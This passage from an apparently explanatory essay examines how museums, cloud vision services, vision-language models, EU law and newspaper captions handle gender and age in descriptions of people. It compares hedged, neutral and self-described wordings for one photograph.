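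Cooper Hewitt starts from the opposite principle, that describers should share whatever they can see with people who cannot. Sina Bahram, who advised both museums, would therefore describe skin colour, which is visible, but not ethnicity, which a describer has to infer. The museums don't apply this distinction consistently, because both allow "older person" without any check even though age is no more visible than ethnicity.

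Scale explains part of the difference. Users were uploading about 350 million pictures a day to Facebook, while the Chicago museum had 2,500 works and could take its time. But Hanley and colleagues point out that a careful human describer can also assign a gender that the person described would reject.

The abstract of *You Got Your DEI in my Accessibility*, a 2022 talk at the library conference Code4Lib, raises the question behind these rules of whether alt text should lead blind readers to the same mistakes that sighted people make. Most captions serve both as a substitute for looking and as a record about the person. A misleading description of apparent gender is still correct as a substitute for looking, because the picture misleads too, but it can be false as a record about the person.

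Archives lean towards the second purpose, since their descriptions last for decades and the people pictured can rarely answer. In 2022 the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, an international library group, advised cataloguers to stop recording gender in the files that identify authors and other named people. Where a catalogue does have a gender field, it needs an "unknown" value, like the one in Google's MIAP labels. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) used first names to guess the gender of artists in the Metropolitan Museum's records and left 618 records, or 41 percent, as "Unknown" to avoid forcing ambiguous or collective attributions into "male" or "female". The study covered only objects with a named maker, which its researchers acknowledge excludes women's uncredited domestic work.

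### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon decided

In February 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service to label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". A spokesperson said this was because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*.

Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop estimating gender, age, emotion, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. It closed these functions to new customers at once and let existing customers use them until June 30, 2023. Microsoft's main concern was that customers could use the results to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It kept the functions for its own accessibility products, including Seeing AI.

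Amazon kept its gender labels. AWS, its cloud division, states in its developer documentation that "male" and "female" refer to how a face looks in one picture and that customers shouldn't use them to determine gender identity. Its example is a male actor who gets the label "female" because he is wearing a long wig and earrings for a role. AWS considers the labels best suited to group statistics, such as the share of women among a platform's users.

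Google and Amazon both start from the premise that appearance doesn't establish gender identity, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether software should label gender. The premise alone doesn't show which company is right, because a label for perceived gender can be accurate and useful. Google has since counted "visually presenting" gender on television. Amazon's approach depends on developers reading the documentation, because the service labels every face "male" or "female" and a developer can print that label under a portrait without the explanation.

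Microsoft's reason is stronger in one respect, because it applies even to accurate predictions. It also explains why a company might let an app for blind people estimate gender but refuse the same function to a shop. But the exempted app, Seeing AI, is the one that misgendered Creo, so the exception leaves some of the harm in place. And by withdrawing predictions of hair and makeup, Microsoft removed the kind of visible detail that nearly all the interviewees preferred to gender labels.

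These decisions are less restrictive than they used to be, because a developer who can't get "woman" from a labelling service can ask a general vision-language model to describe the picture.

### How vision-language models word gender and age

A model's wording depends heavily on the question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tested four small, freely downloadable models on generated pictures of workers whose faces and bodies gave no clue to their gender, with 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "person" or something similar. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80 percent of the delivery drivers male.

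The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. All four answered "male" for 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers and 72 to 97 percent of the babysitters, although women hold more than 90 percent of these jobs in the United States. One model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but still labeled the florist male. The question had no correct answer for these pictures, so only the neutral descriptions were accurate.

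Larger, more recent models can make subtler mistakes. *Strike a POSE* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 800 generated pictures of men and women in various occupations. The model never gave the opposite of the gender requested from the image generator. But in pictures from the standard generator, it called the gender of 13 percent of the women "unclear", compared with 1 percent of the men. Software that wrote "person" whenever the model was unsure would therefore omit women's gender far more often than men's, as Be My AI did with the short-haired woman.

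The format of the answer also affects whether it includes a hedge. Examples in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) include a full sentence about two people who "appear to be" under ten. When the prompt asked for a list, the output was just "F" and "40-59". A prompt in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) requires a single number between 15 and 80 for age, so the answer can't include "about" or be correct for someone of 85. Databases usually store answers in short formats like these, so the hedge is often missing before anyone writes a caption.

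*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that a Gemini model and a GPT model consistently declined to judge from a photograph whether someone was gay. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they declined more than 90 percent of the time. Yet both would edit a photograph to make the person look "gay" or "straight", which relies on the same stereotypes.

Researchers don't agree on what a good caption is, so a model's score depends partly on their choice. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) doesn't count a caption without gendered words as a gender error, but records separately that it reveals no gender. *BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 photographs in which annotators were unsure of the person's gender and 10,780 in which they were not. Its score, where lower is better, is

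√(n² + (g − g₀)²)

Here n is the share of the unclear photographs for which the model uses gendered words, g is the same share for the clear ones, and g₀ is the value of g before any adjustment. If a model starts with n = 0.20 and g = 0.90, its score is 0.20. An adjustment that lowers n to 0.05 and g to 0.75 improves the score to 0.16. A model that never used gendered words, as under Facebook's policy, would score 0.90, which is far worse than the unadjusted model's 0.20.

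### European law

The EU's AI Act defines a biometric categorisation system as AI that assigns people to categories based on biometric data, such as facial images. The definition excludes minor features that another commercial service needs for technical reasons. The Act's preamble mentions sex and age as possible categories, so a program that labels faces "female, 45" normally falls under the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a captioning model when it relies on clothes or the writing on a name badge, which are not biometric data.

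Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and gender identity are not on this list.

A second list covers high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The list includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex and age are protected under EU discrimination law, which suggests that they are among these attributes. But the preamble refers to the sensitive categories in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which include neither sex nor age. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

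Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some police work. This requirement does not give people a way to correct how the software classifies them.

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, and gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data can include opinions and assessments, so a guess about an identifiable person can qualify. A log entry that a classifier returned "female" for a man's picture may be an accurate record of the output, but if a company copies "female" into his customer file as his gender, the file is inaccurate. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies similar rules, advises organisations to mark such inferences as statistical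 guesses, not facts.

Two 2025 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice concern gender directly, though neither involved software. In *Deldits*, the Hungarian authorities had registered a refugee as female although he was a trans man. The court held that they had to correct inaccurate data on gender identity and could ask for relevant evidence, but not proof of surgery. In *Mousse*, it held that a French railway company didn't need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. An organisation that has no use for a person's gender should therefore not collect it, however accurate its software is.

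These rights don't always apply to captions. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, and it lets countries make exceptions for journalism and for archives kept in the public interest.

### One photograph, four wordings

Suppose a local newspaper photographs a speaker at a tenants' meeting. The picture shows a person at a lectern, with short greying hair, round glasses and a dark jacket. Software returns "female, 0.97" and "age 45". The speaker, Robin Hale, is 48 and nonbinary, but the picture editor doesn't know this.

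| Caption | Evidence it needs | Is it right about Hale? |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman, 45" | The person's own statement or a reliable biography, and a date of birth | No, on both gender and age |
| "Appears to be a woman in her forties" | The judgement of people who look at the picture | Right about age, and about appearance if most viewers agree |
| "A person with short greying hair, round glasses and a dark jacket speaks at a lectern" | A clear picture | Yes |
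| "Robin Hale, 48, who is nonbinary, speaks at a tenants' meeting" | Details from Hale, with permission to publish them | Yes |

The first caption, "a woman, 45," is short and suits a news story once a reporter has confirmed it, but the software's output can't replace that confirmation. If the score is calibrated, 97 percent of people who look like this are women. If their ages follow a bell curve centered on 45.5 with a standard deviation of 3 years, only 13 percent of them are 45. If errors in gender and age are unrelated, both parts of the caption would be right for about 13 percent of such people.

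"In her forties" is a much safer age claim, because about 90 percent of these people are between 40 and 49. The second caption can therefore be useful for giving readers a quick impression of an unidentified person in an old photograph when nobody can be asked.

"Appears to be" helps much less with gender than a wider range does with age. A wider range includes more of the people who look 45, but "appears to be a woman" still puts Hale in the same category as before, and "her forties" still states the gender outright. The hedge also doesn't show how doubtful the guess is, since an editor could use it for a score of 0.97 or 0.55. Similarly, Facebook began every image description with "Image may contain" because users found a confidence figure for every tag cumbersome, but the phrase doesn't show which tag is uncertain.

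The hedge is also easy to lose. A search index built from the caption will probably list the picture under "woman", and someone who retells the story will probably call Hale "she". Hale may object even if every reader notices the hedge. Dong and Wang argue that telling people they don't look like their gender is still an insult, and that talking about perceived gender can give strangers' impressions more weight than a person's own account.

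The third caption avoids these problems and works well when the editor can't reach the speaker. Sighted readers can check it against the picture. It is longer, though, and a blind reader may still want to know what most sighted people would assume. Mentioning details such as earrings or a beard can also hint at a gender. One person Bennett and colleagues interviewed doubted that "medium skin tone" means much to someone who has never seen colour.

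The fourth caption is best if Hale's identity matters to the story and Hale wants it published. If the meeting was about rents, the name and role may be enough. Hale may be out to friends but not to a landlord, so permission for one use doesn't cover others. Bennett and colleagues vary their sample caption similarly, using the person's chosen description, "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", when it is known and "a person with darker skin" when it isn't. For friends, they suggest the name "Leila" could be enough.

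Even details people supply about themselves go out of date. The newspaper's archive can store Hale's year of birth and the date of the photograph, so that anyone can work out Hale's approximate age in the picture. Gender can't be calculated this way, so the archive should record who supplied the description of Hale's gender and when, and let Hale change it.
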